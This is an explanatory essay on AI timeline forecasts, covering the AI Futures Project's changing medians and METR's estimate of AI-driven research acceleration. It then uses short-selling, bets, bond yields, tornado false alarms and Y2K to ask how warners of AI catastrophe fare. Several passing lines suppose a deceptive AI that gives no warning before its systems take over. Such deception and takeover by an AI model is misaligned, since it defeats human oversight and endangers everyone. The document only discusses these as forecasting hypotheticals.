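### How one group's dates have moved

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts often enough for outsiders to follow each change. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate coding and then AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Many readers took the year in the title as the group's forecast.

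*AI 2027* forecast the mode, the single most likely year. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50 percent, was later. The two can be far apart. If an event that hasn't happened yet has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, the first year is the most likely, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50 percent until the seventh. When *AI 2027* came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

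The table follows the medians of Kokotajlo and Lifland. By "AGI" the group means AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work, and it also calls this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. An Automated Coder, which comes earlier, is AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

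| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

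In the January 2026 figures, Kokotajlo's median was about two and a half years later than before, and Lifland's was about three and a half years later. Several newspapers reported the figures as a retreat. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says they exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode with a new median.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, then moved the forecasts for both the Automated Coder and AGI earlier again, by about a year and a half. One reason was new data on the length of task that AI can complete, which Kokotajlo now thought doubled every four months rather than the previously estimated five and a half. Another was that Kokotajlo had assumed an Automated Coder must be able to complete tasks that take a person three years, but cut this to one year after being impressed by the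 model Claude Opus 4.6. If the length doubles every four months, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

By August the group preferred a method, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), that starts from coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the required level at 20 and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

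That date depends heavily on the starting figure for uplift, which nobody knows well. A study by the AI evaluation group METR measured uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. The same formula gives May 2029 with a starting figure of 1.2 and September 2027 with a starting figure of 4.

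The medians don't show how wide the authors' ranges were. Lifland saw a 10 percent chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would take until after October 2070. Kokotajlo's corresponding range was narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030. These forecasts assumed that companies would move as fast as technically possible, so a pause or a strict law would push all the dates back.

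### The estimate that brought the dates forward again

Three months later the dates changed again, largely because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

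METR's main measure was an index that combines many capability tests into one score. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR rounded this to "around twice" but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

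The estimate has weaknesses. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the inference that AI caused the faster progress.

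Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why a doubling would be so remarkable. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If their labour and their experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each. AI must then speed up the researchers' labour four to nine times for them to make discoveries two to three times as fast with the same experiments. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough estimate was that AI currently speeds up their labour tenfold.

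On 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out what METR's figures meant for their own forecasts and concluded that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. (Eighty percent of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

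They changed their forecasts at once, and all of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This milestone, which is different from the Automated Coder, is reached when a company would do better with AI alone than with a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had previously given it a 50 percent chance before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

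An outcome with a 4 percent chance doesn't prove the old model wrong, but the authors think it probably was, and they have not settled why. That doubt makes one of their new calculations hard to trust. They kept the old model, discarded every simulated future that didn't match a 1.7-fold speed-up, and found that the remaining futures had a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The result relies entirely on the small share of simulated futures that had seemed least plausible in August. Their simpler methods, which mostly extend recent trends, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

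The surprise also depends on the accuracy of METR's estimate. If the true acceleration were 1.4, the figure that includes other companies' models, the speed-up attributed to AI by the same arithmetic would be only 1.3.

### Why others expect it later

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later had doubts. The first objection in Tadepalli (2026), *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, is that METR studied only AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may soon automate AI research but doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly become superhuman at medicine, law or running a business. They think it would need data from those fields that it can't generate by itself. METR's report doesn't address that step, so it gives them no reason to change their minds.

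Tadepalli's second objection is that METR ruled out computing power for training as the cause of the acceleration, but not computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive would naturally give them more experiments to run. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI, according to one published model.

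The third objection is that the staff's reports of their productivity are hard to believe. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli uses a more cautious figure of 7. Doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the speed of research, because people duplicate each other's work and wait for each other. If speed grows only with the square root of the headcount, a sevenfold speed-up would otherwise take 49 times as many people. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI, and Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree.

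OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median respondent would give up 40 percent of their colleagues to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, this implies a speed-up of only 1.3, and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. However, the baseline was GPT-5.2 rather than no AI, so 1.3 leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher, though not by much. The wide gap between the two companies' answers is a reason to distrust both. In May, in a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already warned that a staff survey of this kind was weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

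Google DeepMind's recovery is another reason for doubt. Its newest public models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although it appeared to have weaker models to work with. Tadepalli argues that if a company's private AI models were the main source of its progress, the companies with the best ones should be increasing their lead. However, DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

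The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam raised a more general doubt about self-improvement more than a decade ago. Chip companies have long used their best computers to design better ones, and this produced decades of steady growth rather than an explosion. Each improvement made the designers more capable, but the next improvement was also harder to find. In Li and colleagues' model, ε would be close to zero in Naam's example. METR's report is some evidence against applying this to AI, since progress has sped up and METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But one year of faster progress can't settle whether gains in AI capability will continue to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

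Ege Erdil of Mechanize also expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His 2040 is for automating everything, while the AI Futures Project's 2027 is for automating AI research, so comparing the two dates exaggerates the disagreement. Erdil's 20 percent before 2029 is more comparable to the project's 35 to 65 percent before 2028. The disagreement is still large, but Erdil doesn't dismiss an early date.

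The dispute is mainly about how much of the acceleration in AI progress comes from AI itself, whether that share will grow faster than research gets harder, and how quickly an AI that excels at research would come to excel at everything else. The first question could be settled fairly soon if companies published how much computing power they use for experiments and measured what happens when researchers work without the newest models. The last may stay open until somebody builds a superhuman AI researcher.

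### How far to trust a single date

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved later by about two and a half years, to December 2030. By November 2026, Kokotajlo and every co-author put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 percent or more. Anyone who had planned around December 2030 would have lost up to three years of expected preparation time in those ten months.

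Forecasters should change their forecasts in response to evidence, but the direction of the next change should be unpredictable. If a person expects that next month they will raise their probability of AGI by 2030, they already have reason to raise it today. Long runs of changes in one direction therefore suggest that a forecaster is reacting too slowly. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. Kokotajlo's went from 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022 without ever moving later, then moved later four times in a row. Runs like these could also come from a series of real surprises, and two people are too few to tell.

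AI progress can look both slower and faster than the same forecast, depending on what is measured. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. By August, their estimate was 70 to 90 percent. In November, METR's figures put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. The first two results describe how far AI had come, and the third describes how much it was speeding up research, so they don't contradict each other. But a reader who saw only one of them would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether *AI 2027* was on track.

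The forecasters' ranges have changed less than their medians. Lifland's August range for the Automated Coder, from 2027 to 2070, includes every median that either forecaster gave for it in 2026. Kokotajlo's range spans little more than three years, which looks narrow given that his median for a related milestone had recently moved by two and a half years. A range as wide as Lifland's is closer to what the evidence supports than a single year is, and the philosopher Toby Ord argues for planning around a broad distribution of this kind.

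## What does the saying about irrational markets and solvency teach about catastrophe predictions?

A person who is right about an outcome can still run out of money or supporters before it comes. Investors have a saying that "markets can remain irrational longer than you can remain solvent." An investor may correctly judge that a share costs far too much, bet against it, and go broke because other people keep buying it.

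Most people attribute the saying to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who died in 1946, but nobody has found it in his writings. His biographer Robert Skidelsky thought it apocryphal, according to Mother Jones. The earliest use listed in WIST (2017), a collection of quotations, is by the financial analyst Gary Shilling in *Forbes* on 15 February 1993. Shilling may have been repeating something traders already said. Popik, who traces the history of phrases, quotes a 1995 newsgroup post whose writer called it "an old trading saying".

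### How a short seller can be right and still lose

A short sale is a way to profit from a falling price. The trader borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number to return to the lender. If the price has dropped, the trader keeps the difference.

Suppose a trader shorts 100 shares at $100. The $10,000 from the sale stays in an account with the broker, together with $5,000 of the trader's own money. The trader's equity is what would remain of that $15,000 after buying back the shares. If the broker requires equity of at least 30 percent of the shares' current value, then at a price of P the trader needs

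15,000 − 100P ≥ 0.3 × 100P

This holds up to a price of about $115.

| Share price | Cost of buying back the shares | Trader's equity | Equity the broker requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| $115 | $11,500 | $3,500 | $3,450 |
| $120 | $12,000 | $3,000 | $3,600 |
| $150 | $15,000 | $0 | $4,500 |
| $20 | $2,000 | $13,000 | $600 |

At $120 the broker demands at least $600 more. If the trader can't pay, the broker buys back the shares and the trader has lost $2,000. The price may later fall to $20, but the trader no longer has the position that would have earned $8,000.

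To keep the position open, the trader needs to know how high the price will go before it falls. Holding through a peak of $200 would take $26,000 in the account, which means $16,000 of the trader's own money instead of $5,000. The profit at the end would still be $8,000.

The danger comes from the borrowing. Hussman (2011), in *Misquoting Keynes*, agrees with the saying but adds that solvency is always a matter of debt. In *Chasing quotes*, the economist John Quiggin (2003) concludes from the saying that someone who spots a bubble should neither own the overpriced asset nor bet on its fall. An investor who follows this advice misses some gains but can wait as long as necessary for the price to fall.

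### Why informed investors don't end a bubble

Quiggin's advice works for people who invest their own savings, but professionals mostly invest other people's. As Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), clients can't easily tell a manager who is early from one who is wrong, so they judge by recent results and withdraw money after losses.

Suppose an asset is really worth $100 but sells for $80, and a manager puts all of a $100 million fund into it. The price then drops to $60, which leaves the fund with $75 million. The asset is now a better bargain, because a recovery to $100 would earn 67 percent instead of 25. But if frightened clients withdraw $25 million, the manager must sell a third of the holdings at the low price, which pushes the price even further below its true value. The same problem occurs in reverse with an overpriced asset. In both cases,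 the investors who best understand the mispricing may be least able to correct it when it is largest.

Tiger Management, one of the world's largest hedge funds, had about $22 billion in 1998. It refused to join the rush into technology shares, which it thought absurdly expensive, and fell behind funds that did. Its clients withdrew $7.7 billion in less than two years, and on 30 March 2000 Tiger announced that it was closing. The Nasdaq index, made up mostly of technology shares, had peaked 20 days earlier and went on to lose more than three quarters of its value. Tiger had other problems, including a large losing bet on the yen, but it had largely followed Quiggin's advice about technology shares and still closed.

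In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003), Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier explain why some traders who know about a bubble buy into it. In their model, traders discover the bubble one after another, without knowing how many others already have. No single trader can burst it, and one who sells too soon misses further gains, so each tries to sell just before the others.

The decision depends on the hazard rate of a crash. If the shares rise by 20 percent a year, safe savings earn 5 percent, and a crash would halve the price, then holding the shares pays as long as the hazard is below

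(0.20 − 0.05) / 0.5 = 30 percent a year

A trader can therefore be certain that the crash will come and still be right to hold on.

An AI company whose leaders think the race is dangerous may reason in the same way, since stopping alone would cost it money and might not stop anyone else. But a trader who sells the day before a crash keeps the profit, whereas the company's leaders would still die with everyone else if they stopped the day before a rival lost control of its AI.

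### What a person who warns about AI can run out of

People who warn about AI use up savings, working years, grants and public attention while they wait. Much of this is controlled by others. Donors can stop giving, staff can leave, and legislators can turn to other problems. The equivalent of insolvency is that, before the danger arrives, they lose the ability to act. A safety institute that closes in 2031 can't help with an AI that becomes dangerous in 2033, however good its arguments were. If an institute predicts a catastrophe in 2030 and none happens, fewer people may listen to it in 2031.

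Hussman's point about debt applies to catastrophe predictions too. A researcher who takes a safety job at an ordinary salary can be ten years wrong about the date and lose little. A person who empties a pension, skips university or borrows heavily because they are sure the date is 2028 is much closer to a short seller. For an institute, the biggest risk is often that its donors will leave. If it depends on yearly grants, it is in Tiger's position and may lose its funding after several quiet years that an endowment would have let it wait out.

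The practical lesson, even for people who expect an early arrival, is to make commitments they can sustain if it comes late. In August 2026, Lifland expected an Automated Coder around 2030 but did not rule out its arriving after 2070.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A short seller who is right makes money, but someone who correctly predicts human extinction gains nothing just from being right, because no one survives to benefit. The prediction can only help them beforehand, if they use it to make the catastrophe less likely or to make better use of the remaining time.

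Traders usually want their predictions to come true, and a short seller is proved right when the share price falls. But people who warn of a catastrophe usually hope to prevent it. If a warning persuades governments to act and nothing terrible happens, the outcome looks the same as it would after a false alarm, so it may not show whether the warning was needed.

Markets and catastrophes differ most in what happens to those who act too late. A trader who shorts a bubble too late only misses a profit, and a fund manager who sits out the bubble can invest again after it bursts. A government that starts preparing for dangerous AI too late may lose everything, with no chance to recover, while one that starts too early wastes some money and effort. The saying is therefore a good reason to make preparations last longer, but not to wait until the danger is obvious.

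### Why don't pessimists bet against the market?

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that people who expect AI to kill everyone should try to profit from that belief. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, he accepts that nobody can collect winnings after the catastrophe, but says that a pessimist can profit from signs of trouble before then. They could short some markets or buy assets that gain when prices swing, then give the money to people in Somalia while there is still time.

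Many pessimists told Cowen that this wouldn't work because a deceptive AI would give no warning. Cowen replies that they must then expect no event or argument over the next twenty years to persuade even a few more investors. He asks why anyone should believe the case for doom today if it will never become more convincing.

That is a fair question for someone who expects no warning signs, but a pessimist can expect plenty of evidence and still have no reason to short shares. AI companies could make enormous profits right up to the moment when their systems take over, so a person who correctly predicted the takeover would lose money on the short sale every year until it happened. Even investors who changed their minds might keep their shares, because cash would also be worthless after extinction. Anyone who did short the market would, like the trader in the earlier example, not know how high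 prices would go before they fell.

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggest betting against long-term government bonds instead. If investors came to expect either extinction or enormous wealth, they would have less reason to save. Borrowers would have to offer higher interest, and existing bonds, which pay the old rates, would lose value. Chow and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has written publicly about his bet against 30-year government bonds. The economists admit that such a bet fails if AI kills everyone overnight, before other investors have noticed the danger.

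The bet would probably have made money since they suggested it. The after-inflation interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. By August 2026 it was about 3 percent, near an 18-year high, as Harry Robertson (2026) of Reuters reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*. Chow and colleagues estimate that a fund of long inflation-linked bonds loses about 20 percent of its value for each percentage point that rates rise, so the fund would have fallen by roughly 28 percent.

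But fear of extinction had little to do with it. Robertson's sources pointed to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. The bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term rates to AI, and most of that fifth to hopes of higher productivity (The News International, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, 2026). Then, on 15 October, an AI scare made investors worry about growth, and rates fell (Yardeni, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, 2026). A pessimist who had shorted bonds would have lost money that day because other investors became more worried about AI.

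### A bet that pays the pessimist first

The economist Bryan Caplan found a way to bet on the end of the world by having the optimist pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100 (Caplan, 2017). If AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth".

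This amounts to a loan that the pessimist repays only if the world survives. Doubling the money in 13 years is equivalent to interest of about 5.5 percent a year after inflation, and Caplan saw the bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates would stay below that. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed elsewhere at 2 percent, the $100 would have grown to a debt of about $129 by 2030. Promising $200 instead makes financial sense only if the chance of not having to pay is above

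1 − 129/200 ≈ 35 percent

If another loan were available at 5.5 percent, any chance, however small, would be enough. So the terms depend on both interest rates and beliefs about AI.

Scott Sumner, another economist, asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the world ended. Yudkowsky explained that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about 2030. He had just lost two large bets while Caplan kept winning, and he jokingly wanted Caplan's winning streak on the side of human survival. So the bet is poor evidence of Yudkowsky's timeline. It also can't test the undated prediction, since AI could still kill everyone after Yudkowsky has paid.

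Greg Colbourn has taken the same kind of bet more seriously. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) paid Colbourn $250 in exchange for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. Since the bet runs for less than four years, Colbourn is in effect borrowing at a real interest rate of at least 19 percent a year. If Colbourn could borrow elsewhere at 2 percent, the chance of extinction by 2030 would have to be at least about 46 percent for the bet to pay off. In a separate €10,000 bet that runs to the end of 2027, Colbourn estimated that AGI was zero to five years away and that the chance of doom would be about 90 percent if it arrived (*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). The other bettor estimated the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year.

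A pessimist who takes such a bet gets little benefit from having the money early if they set aside enough to repay it, but if they spend it, the optimist may never get it back. The optimist is therefore also betting on the pessimist's honesty and finances, which is one reason the sums are usually small.

Caplan also says that pessimists who took their own view seriously would borrow massively to enjoy their last years, and that none he has met claims to be doing so. That doesn't follow for most levels of worry. A 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years lowers the expected cost of a ten-year loan by only about 1 percentage point a year, and most households' borrowing rates exceed the government's by more than that. Borrowing would look far cheaper to someone who is 90 percent sure of doom by 2030, but they may care most about the other 10 percent, in which they are alive, in debt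 and perhaps still able to help. Caplan's argument works best against people who are nearly certain, expect the end soon, and mainly want to enjoy themselves until then.

### What interest rates imply about when AI will arrive

A few bets reveal the views of a few people. Government bonds reflect the decisions of millions of savers, and Chow and colleagues argue that their prices contain a forecast of AI. They start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation:

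r = ρ + σg

Here ρ is how much people prefer having money now, partly because they might die before they can spend it, g is the economy's growth rate, and σ is how much people want to spread their spending evenly over time. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save today. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, conclude that AI raises interest rates in either case.

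The effect could be huge. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives an interest rate of 31 percent. To allow for uncertainty, Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, there is a 15 percent chance that everyone dies and an 85 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent a year. The table shows how much different timelines would have raised the 30-year real interest rate around the start of 2023, when they wrote.

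| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

The actual rate was 1.6 percent, below the 2.8 percent the model gives with no prospect of transformative AI. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors gave very little weight to transformative AI arriving within ten years.

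The rate has since risen by about 1.4 points. If the prospect of AI explained the whole rise, the increase would correspond to somewhat more than a 20 percent chance by 2043. If AI explained only a fifth, the share of the recent rise that ING attributes to it, the chance would be below 10 percent. Both figures are far below the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 percent for TED-AI before 2028. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin said rates were high but nowhere near what they would be if investors shared the expectations common in San Francisco.

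Investors react to AI, but not in the way this theory predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields, the annual returns that investors demand for holding bonds, around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. In the July 2026 version, which covers releases up to December 2025, long-term yields fell around these dates and stayed lower for about six weeks. At some maturities, the average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points.

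Andrews and Farboodi compared these drops with what happened around 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. After they corrected for testing many bonds, a result this strong had about a 4 percent chance of occurring by luck over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release. With a 30-day window the chance was 13 percent, so the finding is less secure than the 15-day result suggests. The drops came mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

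According to the standard formula, yields fall when people expect slower growth or think extinction or limitless wealth less likely. For growth alone to explain the results, each release would have had to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or nearly 1.5 points over all 30. It would be odd if each sign of faster AI progress made investors expect a poorer future. Andrews and Farboodi offer several other explanations. AI might enrich shareholders and make workers poorer, leading workers to save more in safe bonds. Rich shareholders might save most of their gains. Or AI might strengthen the government's finances and make its bonds safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

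Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open models, which anyone can download. A theory in which all AI progress moves interest rates in one direction can't easily account for both results.

Even the predicted direction depends on who would own the AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI replaces all human workers and the people who own the most capital when it arrives get the largest share of its earnings. Everyone therefore competes to own capital beforehand. Lenders give up capital that would have earned them a share of the AI's income, so they demand much more interest. In the model, one-year rates rise to 10–16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition.

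Maresca later built a model with the opposite result. In its main version, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If the same expectation can push rates to 16 percent or to zero, today's 3 percent alone can't rule out short timelines. The current rate is still some evidence against the idea that most investors expect 30 percent growth within a few years, because many other models imply that this belief would raise rates sharply.

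### Why these prices are weak evidence about extinction

Investors can learn even less from interest rates about whether AI will kill everyone. In Chow and colleagues' model, raising the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from zero to 100 percent increases the 30-year rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. Expecting extinction and expecting enormous wealth have nearly the same effect on rates, so an investor who sees a high rate can't tell which one other people expect.

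Andrews and Farboodi found a partial way to separate extinction from other causes. They compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked bonds that mature on the same date. Both are worthless if everyone is dead, so a change in the risk of extinction should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. The ratio did change for longer-term bonds around AI releases, so beliefs about extinction can't be the whole explanation. But the test can't distinguish extinction from a world so rich that money no longer matters, and it doesn't show how likely investors think either one is.

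Chow and colleagues searched for historical evidence on how the risk of extinction affects interest rates and found almost none, so they relied on research about individual life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education when a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that investors can estimate the risk of something that has never happened.

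Markets are usually good at forecasting because anyone who spots a mistake can make money by correcting it. A trader who sees that other investors have underestimated next year's wheat harvest profits when the wheat comes in, but one who sees that they have underestimated the risk of extinction profits only if they change their minds before it happens. Until then, the trader may lose money every year, and clients may leave as Tiger's did. Current bond prices are therefore good evidence that few investors are acting as if extinction were near, but weak evidence that it isn't near.

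## What does a warner lose when a named date passes?

A warner can lose credibility before the danger arrives, just as a short seller can run out of money before the price falls. Many people assume the public will stop listening after a missed date, as the villagers did with the boy who cried wolf. Researchers have tested this assumption on people who live with tornadoes and hurricanes, with mixed results.

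### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, but the share varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to look for a cry-wolf effect in tornado casualties between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of warnings that were false alarms raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent.

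They also found that false alarms led to about as many deaths as longer notice prevented. The weather service therefore couldn't reduce casualties just by warning more readily, because it would catch more tornadoes but people would respond less to its warnings.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people, within a month of severe weather, what they did when they heard a warning, which casualty figures don't show. The odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18 percent lower for each 10-percentage-point increase in the county's false-alarm ratio. Yet residents had little idea what the ratio was. Nearly two thirds rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, and their ratings didn't predict what they did. It is hard to see how false alarms change behaviour if people don't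 notice them, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect. It surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with five years of warning records. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken shelter or collected supplies. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely notice more of the false ones. But the average ratio was nearly 90 percent, so few respondents had received mostly accurate warnings, and the results are weak evidence that accuracy makes no difference.

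A study of hurricanes suggests that a warner can lose trust even when people keep responding to the danger. In 1996 South Carolina's governor ordered almost identical evacuations for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, and both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reports that 42 percent of the coastal residents interviewed evacuated for Bertha and 60 percent for Fran, the stronger storm. The first false alarm evidently hadn't stopped people from leaving, but residents no longer thought official advice particularly reliable, and many used the Weather Channel to judge the danger for themselves.

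A warner's loss also depends on how often the alarm fails and whether anyone explains the failure. According to *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), people usually respond just as well to the next warning after a single false alarm if they understand why it was false. Repeated false alarms can weaken the response. In the town of Carnation, where evacuation sirens have gone off by mistake many times, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up" (Nautilus, *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*).

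These findings apply only partly to AI. Tornado warnings are sometimes right, and everyone knows that tornadoes exist, but warnings of human extinction can never build up a record of successes. The closest case in the tornado research is the roughly 30 percent of Lim and colleagues' respondents whose counties had received only false alarms for five years, and even they could see tornadoes hit other counties.

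People on the coast could also check the governor's warning against a storm track on television. Nobody can track the approach of a superintelligent AI like that, but people can see AI becoming more capable, which may keep the warning plausible after a date has passed. Following a tornado warning means spending an hour in the basement, whereas following an AI warning often requires governments to restrain a very profitable industry for years. That gives people more reason to look for an excuse to ignore the AI warning.

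### Why a prevented disaster looks like a false alarm

A date can also pass without disaster because people acted on the warning. Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. Organisations worldwide spent an estimated $308 billion fixing this before the date, according to Fox Business' *Y2K*. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and much of the public concluded that the problem had been a joke or a hoax, according to Newsday twenty years later. John Koskinen, who oversaw the American repairs, told American RadioWorks' *Separating Hype from Reality* that the only way to be a hero would have been to let half the world stop and then restart it.

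Some of the failures that did occur show that the fault was real. A computer system used by nine British hospitals began miscalculating women's dates of birth in January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from Down's syndrome screening because of it, according to Gulf Times.

The Y2K fault was real, but Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, judged that most of the spending on it was unproductive or at least misdirected. The best evidence for this view is that countries that did little, such as Russia and South Korea, had few problems. If the repairs had prevented a catastrophe, countries that made few repairs should have suffered one.

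There are two good replies. First, *Y2K aftermath* (The CFO, 2000) pointed out that Russia and many poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. Second, software companies sent their corrections to customers everywhere, so even people who had prepared nothing benefited from other people's work (The Conversation, *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*). Neither reply shows that the whole $308 billion was necessary. Small businesses and schools often waited for something to break and then fixed it, which was probably cheaper for many of them.

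People can still use evidence to argue about whether preparing for the year 2000 was necessary, because some organisations prepared and others didn't. If governments restrict AI and nobody dies, there will be no unrestricted world to compare with this one, so the evidence will have to come from before the danger. Programmers could set a test computer's clock forward to 2000, watch it fail, and keep a record of the fault they then repaired. AI developers can likewise publish the dangerous behaviour they find and correct in testing, though such a record shows only that particular faults were real, not that they would have led to extinction.

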